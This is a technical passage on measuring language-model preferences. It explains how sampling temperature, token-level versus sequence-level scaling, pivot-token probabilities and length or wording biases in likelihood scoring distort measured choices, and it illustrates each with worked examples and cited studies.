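That condition can matter a lot, because the formula counts only valid answers. Suppose the two labels in the earlier example have logits of 20 and 15, and the 100,000 other tokens have logits of 0. For this gap of 5 nats, the formula gives T = 2.1, but only about 14% of the output is then a valid label. Multiplying the information by the share of valid output lowers the best temperature to about 1.45. A sample at that temperature provides nearly twice as much information as one at T = 1 and five times as much as one at T = 2.1.

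### What a pilot run can do

A small first batch of trials can replace the guess. In the usual procedure, as Atkinson and Woods describe it, the experimenter starts with a rough estimate, runs a few trials of the design that would be best if that estimate were right, updates the estimate, and repeats until it is accurate enough. Khuri and colleagues point out that this is practical only if responses arrive quickly, which they usually do with language models.

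Suppose a researcher runs a pilot at T = 1, sampling 20 one-letter answers from the model in the running example, and "B" wins 12 to 8. The estimated gap is ln(12/8), or 0.41 nats, about double the true 0.2. Dividing by 2.4 gives a temperature of 0.17 for the main run. Although the pilot estimate was poor, each sample at T = 0.17 carries about 25 times as much information as one at T = 1. A pilot result of 8 to 12 would have led to the same temperature, because the choice of temperature depends only on the size of the gap.

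Unanimous and tied pilots need a separate rule because they imply infinite and zero temperatures, respectively. The researcher can double the temperature after a unanimous pilot or halve it after a tied one, then run another pilot.

Good evidence from statistics supports using two stages. Letsinger (1995), in *Optimal One and Two-stage Designs for the Logistic Regression Model*, compared two-stage designs with designs fixed in advance. With large samples, the two-stage procedure was considerably more efficient when the initial guess was wrong and only slightly less efficient when it was right. Its advantage was even clearer in small samples. Letsinger estimated two parameters and combined the stages with prior assumptions about them, so the exact efficiency gains don't carry over to temperature sampling, although the reason for them still applies.

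If the provider fixes the temperature, the researcher can vary the options instead, as Buchanan and Foster did with their portfolio menus. They fitted one curve to all the answers, so menus in the informative range can make up for those that produce unanimous choices. Varying the options can also help when fitting utility models. If one outcome beats another by 9 nats, a direct comparison at T = 1 is almost always unanimous, but two intermediate outcomes could divide the gap into three steps of about 3 nats each. Adding the steps is valid only if a single scale describes all the choices.

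### Reading the probabilities where the choice is made

Sampling discards information, because the software has already calculated the probability of every label by the time it draws one. Those probabilities are easy to read when the reply is a single token, but harder when it is longer, because the choice may come after introductory words that differ from run to run.

Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, deal with this by letting the model write its reply and then finding what they call the pivot token, the first one that settles which option it has chosen. In "I would choose Pampers", the pivot is the token that begins the brand name. At that position they take the probability of each option and rescale these to sum to one:

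b(j) = P(j) / Σₖ P(k), summed over every option k

They use "model belief" for b, which is a set of token probabilities, and "model choice" for the option the model picks. The term "model belief" doesn't imply that language models have beliefs.

Their first result is that the average of b(j) over many runs equals the probability that the model chooses j. The proof takes the text before the pivot as given. If the next token is one of the options, the chance that it is option j is exactly b(j). Averaging over all the introductions the model might write gives the overall chance of choosing j. The runs must follow the model's own distribution, so this requires T = 1 and no truncation.

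In the running example, three quarters of the replies open with "A" or "B", so the pivot is the first token, and the poem's share of the probability on the two labels is 45%. The other quarter open with "The", so the pivot is the second token, where "poem" has a probability of 90%. The action likelihood is the weighted average, 0.75 × 45% + 0.25 × 90%, or 56.3%.

Sun and Zhang's second result concerns the variance. For a single run and a given option, let c be 1 if the model chooses that option and 0 if it doesn't. Then

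Var(c) = Var(b) + E[b(1 − b)]

The first term on the right comes from differences between introductions, and the second from the randomness of the final draw, which the belief measure removes. The second term can't be negative, so Var(b) is never larger than Var(c), and they are equal only if the introduction always determines the choice. In the running example, Var(b) is 0.038 and Var(c) is 0.246, so sampled choices require about 6.5 times as many runs for the same precision. If the model always answers in one token, Var(b) is zero and one run is enough. Sun and Zhang also prove that, in large samples, the advantage carries over to smooth functions of the shares, such as price sensitivity.

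### The diaper experiment

To see how large the saving might be, Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o to imagine buying diapers in a store and choose between Pampers, Huggies and neither. They kept Huggies at 30 cents each, varied the price of Pampers from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps, and ran the prompt 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices with T = 1. The pivot was on average the sixth token, but its position varied widely.

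The market shares calculated from beliefs and from choices were almost indistinguishable when plotted against price, as expected from the first result. But the variance of a single run, averaged over the prices, was about 24 times as large for choices (0.1109) as for beliefs (0.0046).

They then fitted a standard logit model of demand to 13 of the prices, keeping three for testing. With all 1,000 runs per price, both measures gave a price coefficient of −0.463, meaning that each extra cent lowered the log-odds of buying Pampers instead of neither brand by 0.463 nats. They repeated the fit on smaller random subsets. With one run per price, beliefs gave −0.468 on average, while choices gave −8.754 and varied widely between subsets. The likely cause is the same as with unanimous answers. If Pampers is chosen at every price up to some point and never above it, a steeper curve always fits better,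 so the estimate diverges towards minus infinity.

| Required accuracy of the price coefficient | Runs per price, beliefs | Runs per price, choices |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10%, with 95% probability | 5 | 93 |
| Within 5%, with 95% probability | 16 | 383 |

The roughly twentyfold saving comes from one model and one product. The variance formula implies that it would differ for other models and products, depending on how far the opening words already decide the answer. The advantage also disappears with more data. On the three test prices, beliefs predicted the model's choices much better than sampled choices did when there were only one, two or three runs per price, but by 100 runs the sampled choices did slightly better. The benchmark throughout was GPT-4o's own choices, so the experiment tests how efficiently researchers can measure a model, not whether its choices match people's.

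Sun and Zhang also varied the temperature between 0 and 1.8 with Pampers priced at 31 cents. Below T = 1, sampled choices exaggerated the lead of Pampers, the more popular brand, while the average belief stayed close to the market share at T = 1. Above T = 1, both measures moved towards an even split, but the choices moved further. Above T = 1.8, the replies became nonsensical.

The beliefs moved because temperature affects which introductions the model writes, and the probabilities at the pivot depend on the introduction. This happens even though temperature only changes how the software draws tokens from the model's probabilities. In the running example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the share of replies that open with "The" from 25% to 18%, which lowers the average belief in the poem from 56% to 53%. The reading is independent of temperature only when the pivot is the first token.

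The method needs token probabilities, and Sun and Zhang could get only the top 20 at each position for their experiment. They expect more difficulty with models that reason at length before answering. The provider may hide the reasoning, and reasoning that covers several options in turn may have no obvious pivot. Even with full access, the method could save little. If the reasoning already determines the choice, b will be close to 0 or 1 when the model names an option.

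## What happens to multi-token answers when the temperature changes?

For a one-token choice, temperature divides the log-odds between any two options by T, and a researcher who knows T can undo this by multiplying by T. When a reply has several tokens, the software applies the temperature at each one, so the effect on the full answer depends partly on the probabilities of the other tokens the model could have chosen at each step.

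### One temperature per token or one per answer

Let a stand for 1/T, and let p(y) be the probability of a complete answer y at T = 1. Sequence-level temperature treats each complete answer as a single option, raises its probability to the power a and renormalises once:

P_seq(y) = p(y)^a / Σ p(y′)^a, summed over every complete answer y′

The log-odds between two complete answers are then a times their value at T = 1, just as for two tokens. But nobody can calculate this sum for free-form text, which has too many possible answers. Ordinary samplers use token-level temperature instead, which renormalises at every position:

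P_tok(y) = p(y)^a / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Zₜ = Σ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)^a, summed over every token v

The sequence-level and token-level distributions have the same numerators. The sequence-level denominator is the same for every answer, while the token-level denominator is a product that varies between answers because it depends on the text already written. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) gives this dependence as the reason the two distributions generally differ.

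Papers use different names for this distinction. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) uses the terms local and global temperature, and *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) uses myopic and long-horizon temperature. Much of the recent work is on mathematical reasoning, where sampling from the sequence-level distribution at low temperature (the "power distribution") is a way to get better answers from a model without training it.

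In the running example, the model picks the poem 56.3% of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the poem's share falls to 50.7% with token-level temperature and 49.1% with sequence-level temperature. If the choice had been a single token, the share would have risen to 62%. The share falls because the poem's probability is split between two answers, while most of the probability of sorting the names belongs to "B". Both kinds of temperature act on wordings, so neither gives the right result for the choice.

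The correction from the one-token case therefore fails too. Multiplying the token-level log-odds by T = 0.5 gives the poem an estimated share of 50.4% at T = 1, but its true share is 56.3%.

### The entropy term

What separates the two formulas is the product of the normalisers, and each normaliser has a simple meaning. The Rényi entropy of order a is

Hₐ = ln( Σ p(v)^a ) / (1 − a)

It is a variant of ordinary entropy, which it approaches as a approaches 1. When k tokens are equally likely, it equals ln k, whatever the order. As Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, point out, rearranging the definition gives

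ln Zₜ = (1 − a) Hₐ(t)

where Hₐ(t) is the Rényi entropy of the next-token distribution at position t. Write R(y) for the sum of these entropies along answer y. The token-level log-odds between two answers are then

ln( P_tok(y) / P_tok(y′) ) = a ln( p(y) / p(y′) ) + (a − 1)( R(y) − R(y′) )

The first term is the sequence-level result. The second is an entropy bias. It is zero for every pair of answers only at T = 1, where all the normalisers equal 1.

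The direction of this bias depends on the temperature. Below T = 1, a − 1 is positive, and token-level sampling favours answers whose wording the model was uncertain about more than sequence-level sampling does. Above T = 1, a − 1 is negative, and token-level sampling favours those answers less. The bias doesn't depend on what the answer says, so uncertainty between "I'd" and "I would" can cause it just as easily as uncertainty between tasks.

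In the running example, "A" needs no further token, while "The" is followed by "poem" with probability 0.9 or "list" with probability 0.1. At T = 0.5, the normaliser for this second token is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Dividing by 0.82 raises the odds of both "The poem" and "The list" against "A" by a factor of 1.22.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also have some experimental evidence for the direction of the effect at low temperature. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B towards the original model's sequence-level distribution at a = 4, and another towards its token-level distribution at a temperature of 0.25. They then measured the original model's average next-token entropy along the answers each copy wrote. It was 0.32 times its usual level for the first copy's answers and 0.47 times for the second's. Token-level sharpening therefore kept more of the answers with uncertain wording, as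 the formula predicts. Part of this gap may instead be because the first copy ended up considerably sharper overall, with a fitted exponent of 2.02 compared with 1.14 for the second, where 1 means no sharpening.

### How the two temperatures can disagree about the winner

To see how large the entropy bias can be, suppose a model starts its reply with the first word of answer A with probability 0.4 and then has only one way to finish. It starts with the first word of answer B with probability 0.6 and then has four equally likely ways to finish, so each full wording of B has a probability of 0.15.

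At T = 0.5, token-level temperature squares the first-token probabilities, giving 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B. A therefore gets 0.16/0.52, or 31%, and B's four endings remain equally likely. Sequence-level temperature squares the probability of each complete string. A has one string with weight 0.16, and B has four with weight 0.0225 each, or 0.09 in total, so A gets 64%.

| Temperature | A's share, token-level | A's share, sequence-level |
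|---|---|---|
| Limit as T approaches 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 64% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 45% | 29% |
| Limit as T grows | 50% | 20% |

The table assumes the model can write only these five strings. The two columns agree at T = 1 and move in opposite directions on either side of it. When T is near zero, token-level sampling takes the most likely first token, so it always chooses B, even though A is by far the most likely complete answer. Shih and colleagues mention this limit as an easy way to see that the two methods differ.

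Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that sampling at a low temperature is different from sampling from p(y)^a, though they note that the two are commonly thought to be the same. A possible next token's ordinary probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete answers it could lead to. Token-level temperature raises this sum to the power a, whereas sampling from p(y)^a raises each answer's probability to the power a before adding them. When a is above 1, sampling from p(y)^a therefore gives less weight to tokens with many improbable continuations, and more to tokens with a few probable ones, than token-level temperature does.

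Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, turned this into an exact figure for any two candidate tokens i and j:

sequence-level odds / token-level odds = exp( (1 − a)( Hₐ(i) − Hₐ(j) ) )

Here Hₐ(i) is the Rényi entropy of the distribution over complete continuations of token i. The formula holds because the sequence-level weight of token i is p(i)^a times the sum of its continuations' probabilities, each raised to the power a. In the example, A's continuation has zero entropy and B's has an entropy of ln 4, so at a = 2 the ratio is exp(ln 4) = 4. This matches the odds of A against B, which are 0.44 at token level and 1.78 at sequence level.

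The same relationship explains why one-token choices don't have this problem. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes the sequence-level distribution as low-temperature sampling with a correction for what each token is likely to lead to. The correction vanishes at the last token because nothing follows it, so token-level and sequence-level temperature have the same effect on a one-token choice.

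Changing the token-level temperature can't always reproduce the effect of a sequence-level temperature. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two first tokens are equally likely. One leads to complete answers with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and the other leads to two answers with probabilities of 0.25 each. A sequence-level temperature of 0.5 gives the first tokens probabilities of 57.6% and 42.4%, respectively. Every token-level temperature leaves them at 50% each, even if the temperature differs by position.

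### Which temperature suits a preference question?

Which kind of temperature is better for measuring preferences depends on what the branches in the text represent. In the example with answers A and B, the first token settles the choice and everything after it is wording. Token-level temperature therefore affects the choice exactly as it would a one-token choice, and the usual correction works. A share of 31% at T = 0.5 has log-odds of −0.81, and halving this gives −0.41, which corresponds to the 40% share at T = 1. Sequence-level temperature penalises B only because the model has four ways to phrase it.

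Shih and colleagues give an example of the opposite effect, in which a language model chooses between "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door". Each action has a probability of 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 goes to irrelevant replies. Lowering the token-level temperature to get rid of the irrelevant replies also skews the choice between actions, because two of them start with "tap". The first-token probabilities are therefore 0.6 for "tap" and 0.3 for "close". At T = 0.5, valid answers split 40%, 40% and 20%, although the model had no preference between the three. As T approaches zero, the probability of "close door" also approaches zero. At T = 2, the bias reverses, and "close door" gets 41% of valid answers while the others get 29% each. Sequence-level temperature gives each action a third of valid answers at every setting, because each action has exactly one string and all three strings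 are equally likely.

This error can occur in any experiment where the model writes out the name of its choice. For instance, two of three options may start with the same word, as in "write a poem", "write an essay" and "sort a list", or two names may start with the same word fragment. Single-token labels avoid the error if the reply consists only of the label, and sampling at T = 1 avoids it for any reply.

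Shih and colleagues fine-tuned models on text weighted by its likelihood, so that ordinary sampling would approximate the distribution produced by sequence-level temperature. On a multiple-choice analogy task, this improved the accuracy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by 10% over token-level temperature. The task had right answers, so the gain is weak evidence about which method represents a preference better.

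### The high-temperature limit

As T grows, each token's probability approaches 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The token-level probability of any particular string of n tokens therefore approaches

V^(−n)

As the temperature increases without limit, an answer's probability comes to depend only on its length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the probability of a two-token answer approaches 10⁻¹⁰ and that of a five-token answer approaches 10⁻²⁵, so the shorter answer becomes 10¹⁵ times more likely. If every answer must finish with an end token, both probabilities shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays the same.

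The entropy bias is at its maximum here. Every position has an entropy close to ln V, or 11.5 nats, so each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability by about another 11.5 nats. This penalty adds to any length bias the answers have at T = 1.

The effect appears well before the temperature gets near this limit. Suppose, for example, that each token of both answers has a logit of 20 at its position, and that 100,000 other tokens have a logit of 0. At T = 1 the model is almost certain of every token, so length makes hardly any difference.

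| Temperature | Probability of each correct token | Odds of the two-token answer against the five-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% | 1.0006 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 86% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 18% | 170 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 6 billion to 1 |
| Limit as T grows | 0.001% | 10¹⁵ to 1 |

Real models become incoherent at similar temperatures. *Before and After Temperature* (2026) took the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of a model's probability before temperature scaling, and measured how much probability they held afterwards. The average was 98.2% at T = 0.8 and 86.8% at T = 1.5. If each token had an independent 86.8% chance of coming from this set, a two-token answer would stay inside it 75% of the time and a five-token answer 49% of the time. A researcher who raises the temperature to make unanimous choices informative, and then discards unreadable replies, would discard a larger share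 of the long answers than of the short ones, so the option with the longer name would seem less popular than it is.

Sequence-level temperature has a different limit. To apply it, the researcher fixes a set of k complete answers, reads each answer's probability p(y) at T = 1, raises it to the power a, and renormalises over the set. As a approaches zero, every p(y)^a approaches 1, so each answer's share approaches 1/k regardless of its length.

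Even when every string gets an equal share, a choice with more strings gets a larger total. If ten of the strings on a list choose the poem and two choose the sorting, the poem's share approaches 83% as the temperature rises, only because the researcher thought of more ways to say it. Likewise, A gets 20% in the last row of the earlier table because it has one of the five strings.

In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each factual question from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A separate model then grouped two answers together if each implied the other, so that "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" counted as one. Lamb and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to turn such groups into probabilities. They compared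 seven methods, the simplest of which counts the answers in each group. Conventional fixed temperatures produced poorly calibrated probabilities, which did not match how often the groups were correct. Choosing the token-level temperature on a separate set of questions improved calibration under all seven methods.

The share of answers with each meaning depends on both the sampling temperature and how the answers are grouped. Lamb and colleagues could tell which temperature was best because their questions had correct answers. Their method can't be used to choose a temperature for measuring preferences, because questions about what a model prefers have no correct answers.

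### When a higher temperature makes answers less varied

A higher temperature never lowers the entropy of a single-token choice. Mattei and Loureiro use a small invented model to show that this guarantee fails for longer answers under token-level temperature. The model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.51 if the first was 1, but only 0.01 if the first was 0.

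By the chain rule for entropy, the total entropy is the entropy of the first token plus the average entropy of the second. This total is 1.077 nats at T = 0.1 but only 1.058 nats at T = 1/3. As the temperature rises, the first token becomes only slightly less predictable, but its probability of being 1 falls from 60% to 53%. More answers therefore begin with the other token, after which the second token is almost certain. As a result, the second token's average entropy falls by more than the first token's entropy rises. Total entropy keeps falling until T is a little above 0.5, then rises towards its limit of 1.386 nats, the value for four equally likely strings.

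The drop is only about 2%, and it depends on numbers that Mattei and Loureiro picked to produce it. They leave its relevance to real language models for future work.

Their toy model also illustrates what might happen to a measured preference. Suppose the first token is just an opening word and the second is the model's choice. Close to T = 0, the model always writes 1 twice, so it always chooses option 1. It chooses option 1 in 36% of replies at T = 0.1, 28% at T = 1/3, and 26.5% at T = 1. The favoured option therefore changes between T close to 0 and T = 0.1. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1/3 makes the choices more lopsided, which can't happen when the choice is a single token after a fixed prompt.

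### Sampling at a sequence-level temperature

The sequence-level sum has too many terms to calculate, so researchers have looked for ways to sample from the distribution without it. Zhang and colleagues used rejection sampling, which draws an answer at T = 1 and keeps it with a probability proportional to p(y)^(a − 1). This gives the right distribution for temperatures below 1 and is practical for short replies. In the running example at T = 0.5, it would keep 81% of the draws.

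Long texts are harder because nearly all of them have tiny probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also found that the most likely texts were often bad. When 146 crowdworkers rated sentences, quality rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, because the most probable sentences tended to be repetitive. They therefore discarded texts above a likelihood cut-off, but their method still did worse than ordinary token-by-token sampling.

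Later methods approximate the sequence-level distribution. Karan and Du repeatedly rewrite the end of a draft and accept or reject each revision according to its likelihood. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many drafts in parallel and gives each one a weight that corrects for the token-level normalisers. Both methods would reach the exact distribution with unlimited computing time.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) report in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that, with realistic amounts of computation, power samplers don't produce answers in the right proportions. They ran the Power-SMC method with 64 drafts at a = 4. Within 64 tokens of each reset, the weights had become so uneven that only about eight drafts still counted, and by the end all the drafts descended from six distinct beginnings. On one mathematics problem, the likelihoods of the finished answers hardly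 changed between a = 1.5 and a = 4, although a is supposed to control them. Talwar and colleagues conclude that these samplers work as a search for likely answers. That may be good enough for mathematics, but measuring preferences requires the right proportions.

A researcher with a short list of written answers doesn't need these samplers, because the sum has only one term per answer and can be computed exactly at any temperature. But the calculation still multiplies the log-odds between any two complete answers by a. At T = 0.5, this doubles the advantage an answer gets from its wording as well as the advantage it gets from its content.

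## Why do likelihood comparisons favour short and predictable answers?

A researcher who scores written answers compares the probabilities of particular strings, and these depend on wording even at T = 1. Suppose that a string s can only express the choice a. By the chain rule, its log-likelihood has two parts:

ln P(s | x) = ln P(a | x) + ln P(s | a, x)

The first part is the log of the action likelihood, which the researcher wants to know. In the second, P(s | a, x) is the share of replies choosing a that use the exact wording s. Comparing one string per option gives the right log-odds only if this share is the same for both strings. In the running example, "The poem" makes up 40% of the replies that pick the poem, while "The list" makes up 6% of those that pick the sorting, so comparing these two strings gave the poem 90% when its true share was 56%.

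### The cost of extra tokens

Raw log-likelihood can favour short answers because no token's probability exceeds 1, so each extra token lowers an answer's log-likelihood or leaves it unchanged. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), which compares ways of testing base models (models trained only to predict text), gives this explanation.

Suppose each token has a probability of about 37%, so it lowers an answer's log-likelihood by 1 nat. Five extra tokens then lower it by 5 nats, making the answer about 148 times less likely. If the model prefers the option with the longer answer by 2 nats, it chooses that option 88% of the time, but the shorter answer still scores 3 nats higher. A researcher who normalised these scores would report a 95% preference for the option that the model picks 12% of the time.

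Longer answers have lower likelihoods mostly because they usually contain more places where the model could easily have continued in another way. An extra token barely lowers the likelihood when the model is almost certain of it, as with "America" after "the United States of".

Some of the probability an answer loses depends on its number of tokens. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, mention that models may give too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step. If this took away 2% of the probability at each step, a 20-token answer would lose about a third of its probability, or 0.4 nats.

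The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can also affect a word's probability, because it may represent the word as one token or as two. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* that a perfect model would give the word the same probability either way. To measure the effect in real models, they used the fact that common tokenisers rank candidate tokens and keep those above a cut-off. Candidates just above and just below the cut-off are otherwise similar, so a jump in probability there shows the effect of having a single token. The jump was about 1 nat in models with 850 million parameters and up to 2.88 nats, a factor of about 17, in models with fewer than 100 million.

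These models are tiny by current standards, and the effect may be weaker in large ones. But even a 1-nat difference turns an even split between two names into 73 to 27. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) lists frequency-based tokenisation among several reasons why models perform worse on Arabic names associated with Arab culture. This weaker performance can look like a bias towards Western names.

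### Stock phrases and scattered meanings

Even when two answers are the same length, a likelihood comparison can favour the one with fewer possible wordings. Suppose a model favours X over Y by 70 to 30, and has ten equally likely wordings for X but only two for Y. Each wording of X then has a probability of 0.07, and each wording of Y has 0.15. A researcher who writes one sentence for each option and compares their likelihoods will find Y ahead by 68 to 32. The model's preference for X adds 0.85 nats to the log-likelihood of X's sentence relative to Y's, but having five times as many wordings subtracts ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

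In the formula at the start of this section, the term ln P(s | a, x), averaged over the replies in which the model picks a, equals minus the entropy of the wording. Uncertainty about how the model would phrase an option therefore lowers the option's score, on average, by that entropy in nats. This entropy bias in scoring favours options that have a stock phrase.

Counting sampled replies by option, as Sauter and Schirmer did, avoids this bias.

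The bias can help when a question has a right answer. Holtzman and colleagues tested several scoring methods on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and found that raw probability did best. Many of the answers were stock phrases, such as one about ocean water that "evaporates and then condenses in the air". In a preference experiment, the scores alone do not distinguish a favoured option from a familiar phrase. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tests models' grammar on sentences with increasingly rare words, similarly notes that a sentence's likelihood can reflect naturalness, expected vocabulary and length as well as grammaticality.

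### Surface form competition

Holtzman and colleagues gave the usual name, surface form competition, to the problem of probability being split among different wordings of the same answer. In their example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, leaving less for "whirlpool bath", the only sensible answer on the list.

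Their main experiment compared scoring methods on 16 sets of questions, using eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Depending on the model, dividing each answer's probability by its probability without the question was best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of the sets, while raw probability was best or tied on 6% to 25%.

This shows that the adjustment helps, but not that competition between wordings is the reason. To test the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed one set of questions. The original version gives the model "The bar closed because" and scores the continuations "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The reversed version scores the same words, "the bar closed", after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Because the scored words are the same, neither option can gain from its wording. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM"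 barely changed the meaning but lowered the log-likelihood from about −16 to −20, making the continuation about 55 times less probable. In the reversed version, both times gave about −12.

On the full set, reversing the questions raised raw probability's accuracy in only four of the eight models and lowered it slightly in three, including the two largest. These results give weaker support to Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that competition is the main reason raw probability performs poorly. They suspect that the original questions are phrased more naturally, which could hide part of the benefit of reversing them.

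Two years later, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can change the winner. Let M be the total probability of the listed answers, and p₁ and p₂ the probabilities of the top two. All other strings together have a probability of 1 − M. Even if every one of them were a rewording of the second answer, the first would still win as long as

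1 − M < p₁ − p₂

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Even if "puddle" gained all of the remaining 0.10, it would reach only 0.45, still less than "whirlpool bath". In the illustration with X and Y, the two sentences have probabilities of 0.07 and 0.15. The remaining 0.78 is far larger than the gap of 0.08, so the scores do not show which option the model favours.

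This check needs only the scores, so it works for preference questions too. It is of little use for sentence-length answers, because any particular sentence is very improbable. At 1 nat per token, a 20-token answer has a probability of about two in a billion, which leaves nearly all the probability unaccounted for.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested six models on three sets of questions. When the prompt listed the answers with letters and included one worked example, every model put almost all its probability on the listed answers. Accuracy didn't always improve as this probability rose. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the rank correlation between accuracy and this probability was 0.98 or higher for text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5, which had further training to follow instructions. For two base models, curie and OPT 30B, it was −0.84. Listing the options removes most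 of the competition between wordings, but it also changes the prompt, which may change the model's answer.

All these models are now old, but the sensitivity to wording remains. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 1 billion parameters each, one on English web text and the other on the same text translated into Spanish and back. The models therefore saw the same facts in different words. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, the first model scored 44.5% and the second 40.1%. When each option was scored by its most probable paraphrase, the first model lost its lead, scoring 41.5% to the second's 42.7%.

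In another test, they replaced only the correct answers in ARC Easy with their most probable paraphrases, which raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model by about 8 points. Replacing only the wrong answers lowered it by about 12 points. The directions of these changes were expected, because the most probable paraphrase can only help the answer it replaces. Their size shows how much a result can depend on the phrases a test writer happens to choose. Janeiro and colleagues found similar sensitivity in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

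The models generally favoured simple, standard expressions, such as "speed of movement" over "the rate of the motion". Predictability can outweigh length, since the models also favoured the eight-word "A diamond is worth a lot of money" over the four-word "Diamonds are very valuable".

### When averages favour long answers

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens is meant to correct length bias, but it can overcorrect, because tokens tend to become easier to predict as an answer goes on. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that the average log-probability of a token rises with its position in the reply and with its distance from the last punctuation mark. They attribute the first pattern to the growing context, and point out that both patterns give longer replies an unfair advantage.

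A simple case shows why. If the first token of an answer costs c nats and each later token costs d, the average cost per token in an answer of n tokens is

d + (c − d)/n

When c is larger than d, this average falls as the answer gets longer, even though the total cost keeps rising.

A short piece of text can have a higher total log-probability than a longer one that is more predictable per token. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, give two steps from written solutions to mathematics problems, both of which begin with "But again". The first has 8 tokens and an average log-probability of −2.15, and the second has 67 tokens and an average of −0.41. Multiplying by length gives totals of about −17 and −27, so the short step's total is about 10 nats higher despite its lower average.

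They then used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to score 16,000 solutions to 800 problems. Four selection rules, based on the average probability or entropy of the tokens, each picked 5 of the 20 solutions to every problem. All four favoured solutions with longer steps. Their explanation is that the first token of a step is hard to predict, because the reasoning could go in several directions there, and that this token has less effect on the average when the step is long.

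The same dilution could affect preference measurements. If a model's answer begins "I'd rather write the poem because" and continues with a paragraph of reasons, the first few words settle the choice. The longer that paragraph is, the less those words count towards the average.

### A stereotype and a taste that depended on the score

These biases can reverse a measured attitude as well as change accuracy. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) tests for stereotypes about veterans and internally displaced people, using 1,007 sets of three sentences in Ukrainian, with an English translation. In each set, one sentence states a stereotype, one counters it, and one describes the same group in an unrelated situation.

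The counter-stereotype is longer than the stereotype in 84% of the sets, possibly because it usually explains an outcome by individual circumstances, which takes more words. Summed log-likelihoods therefore favour the stereotype, while averages per token or per byte favour the counter-stereotype. The same model can look prejudiced or the reverse, depending on how the researcher combines its token probabilities.

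Makovska and colleagues added controls with a neutral group, which reduce the effect of sentence length but don't remove it. Their main finding is that four of six models prefer stereotypical Ukrainian sentences about at least one of the two groups, though some of this preference may still be due to length.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, found a similar reversal in recommendations, where a language model predicts which product a customer will choose next by writing its title. They divided products by title length into five groups that each accounted for an equal share of customers' actual choices in the test data. The model recommended too many products with short titles under summed scores, and too many with long titles under length-normalised scores. Because the model could write only titles from the catalogue, long titles often contained many tokens with few possible alternatives,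 and these easy tokens raised the average. A researcher relying on either score would have concluded that customers' tastes depended on title length.

Length doesn't always have this effect. In *Histoires Morales* (2025), a French dataset that pairs moral actions with immoral ones, two base models gave the moral action a higher likelihood only about half the time, and adjusting for length in bytes made almost no difference. Length distorts a result when it varies systematically with what the researcher is measuring, as it does in the Ukrainian test.

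### A learned taste for long options

When a prompt lists the options and the model replies with a letter, every answer is one token long. Summing and averaging then give the same score, so any preference for longer options must come from the model itself.

Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, found such a preference in models that process both images and text. Each question shows a photograph, for instance of a bird, and asks the model to choose from four descriptions. The researchers used GPT-4o to write long and short versions of the descriptions and combined them in four ways. The table gives the accuracy of two models on bird questions that don't name the species.

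| Correct description | Wrong descriptions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | 71.2% | 65.3% |
| Short | Short | 62.8% | 54.5% |
| Short | Long | 45.2% | 54.5% |
| Long | Short | 92.8% | 80.0% |

Compared with questions where all four descriptions were long, accuracy across several models and subjects fell by 2 to 38 points when only the correct description was short, and rose by 1 to 70 points when only the correct one was long. This may be partly because a longer description gives the model more details to check against the picture.

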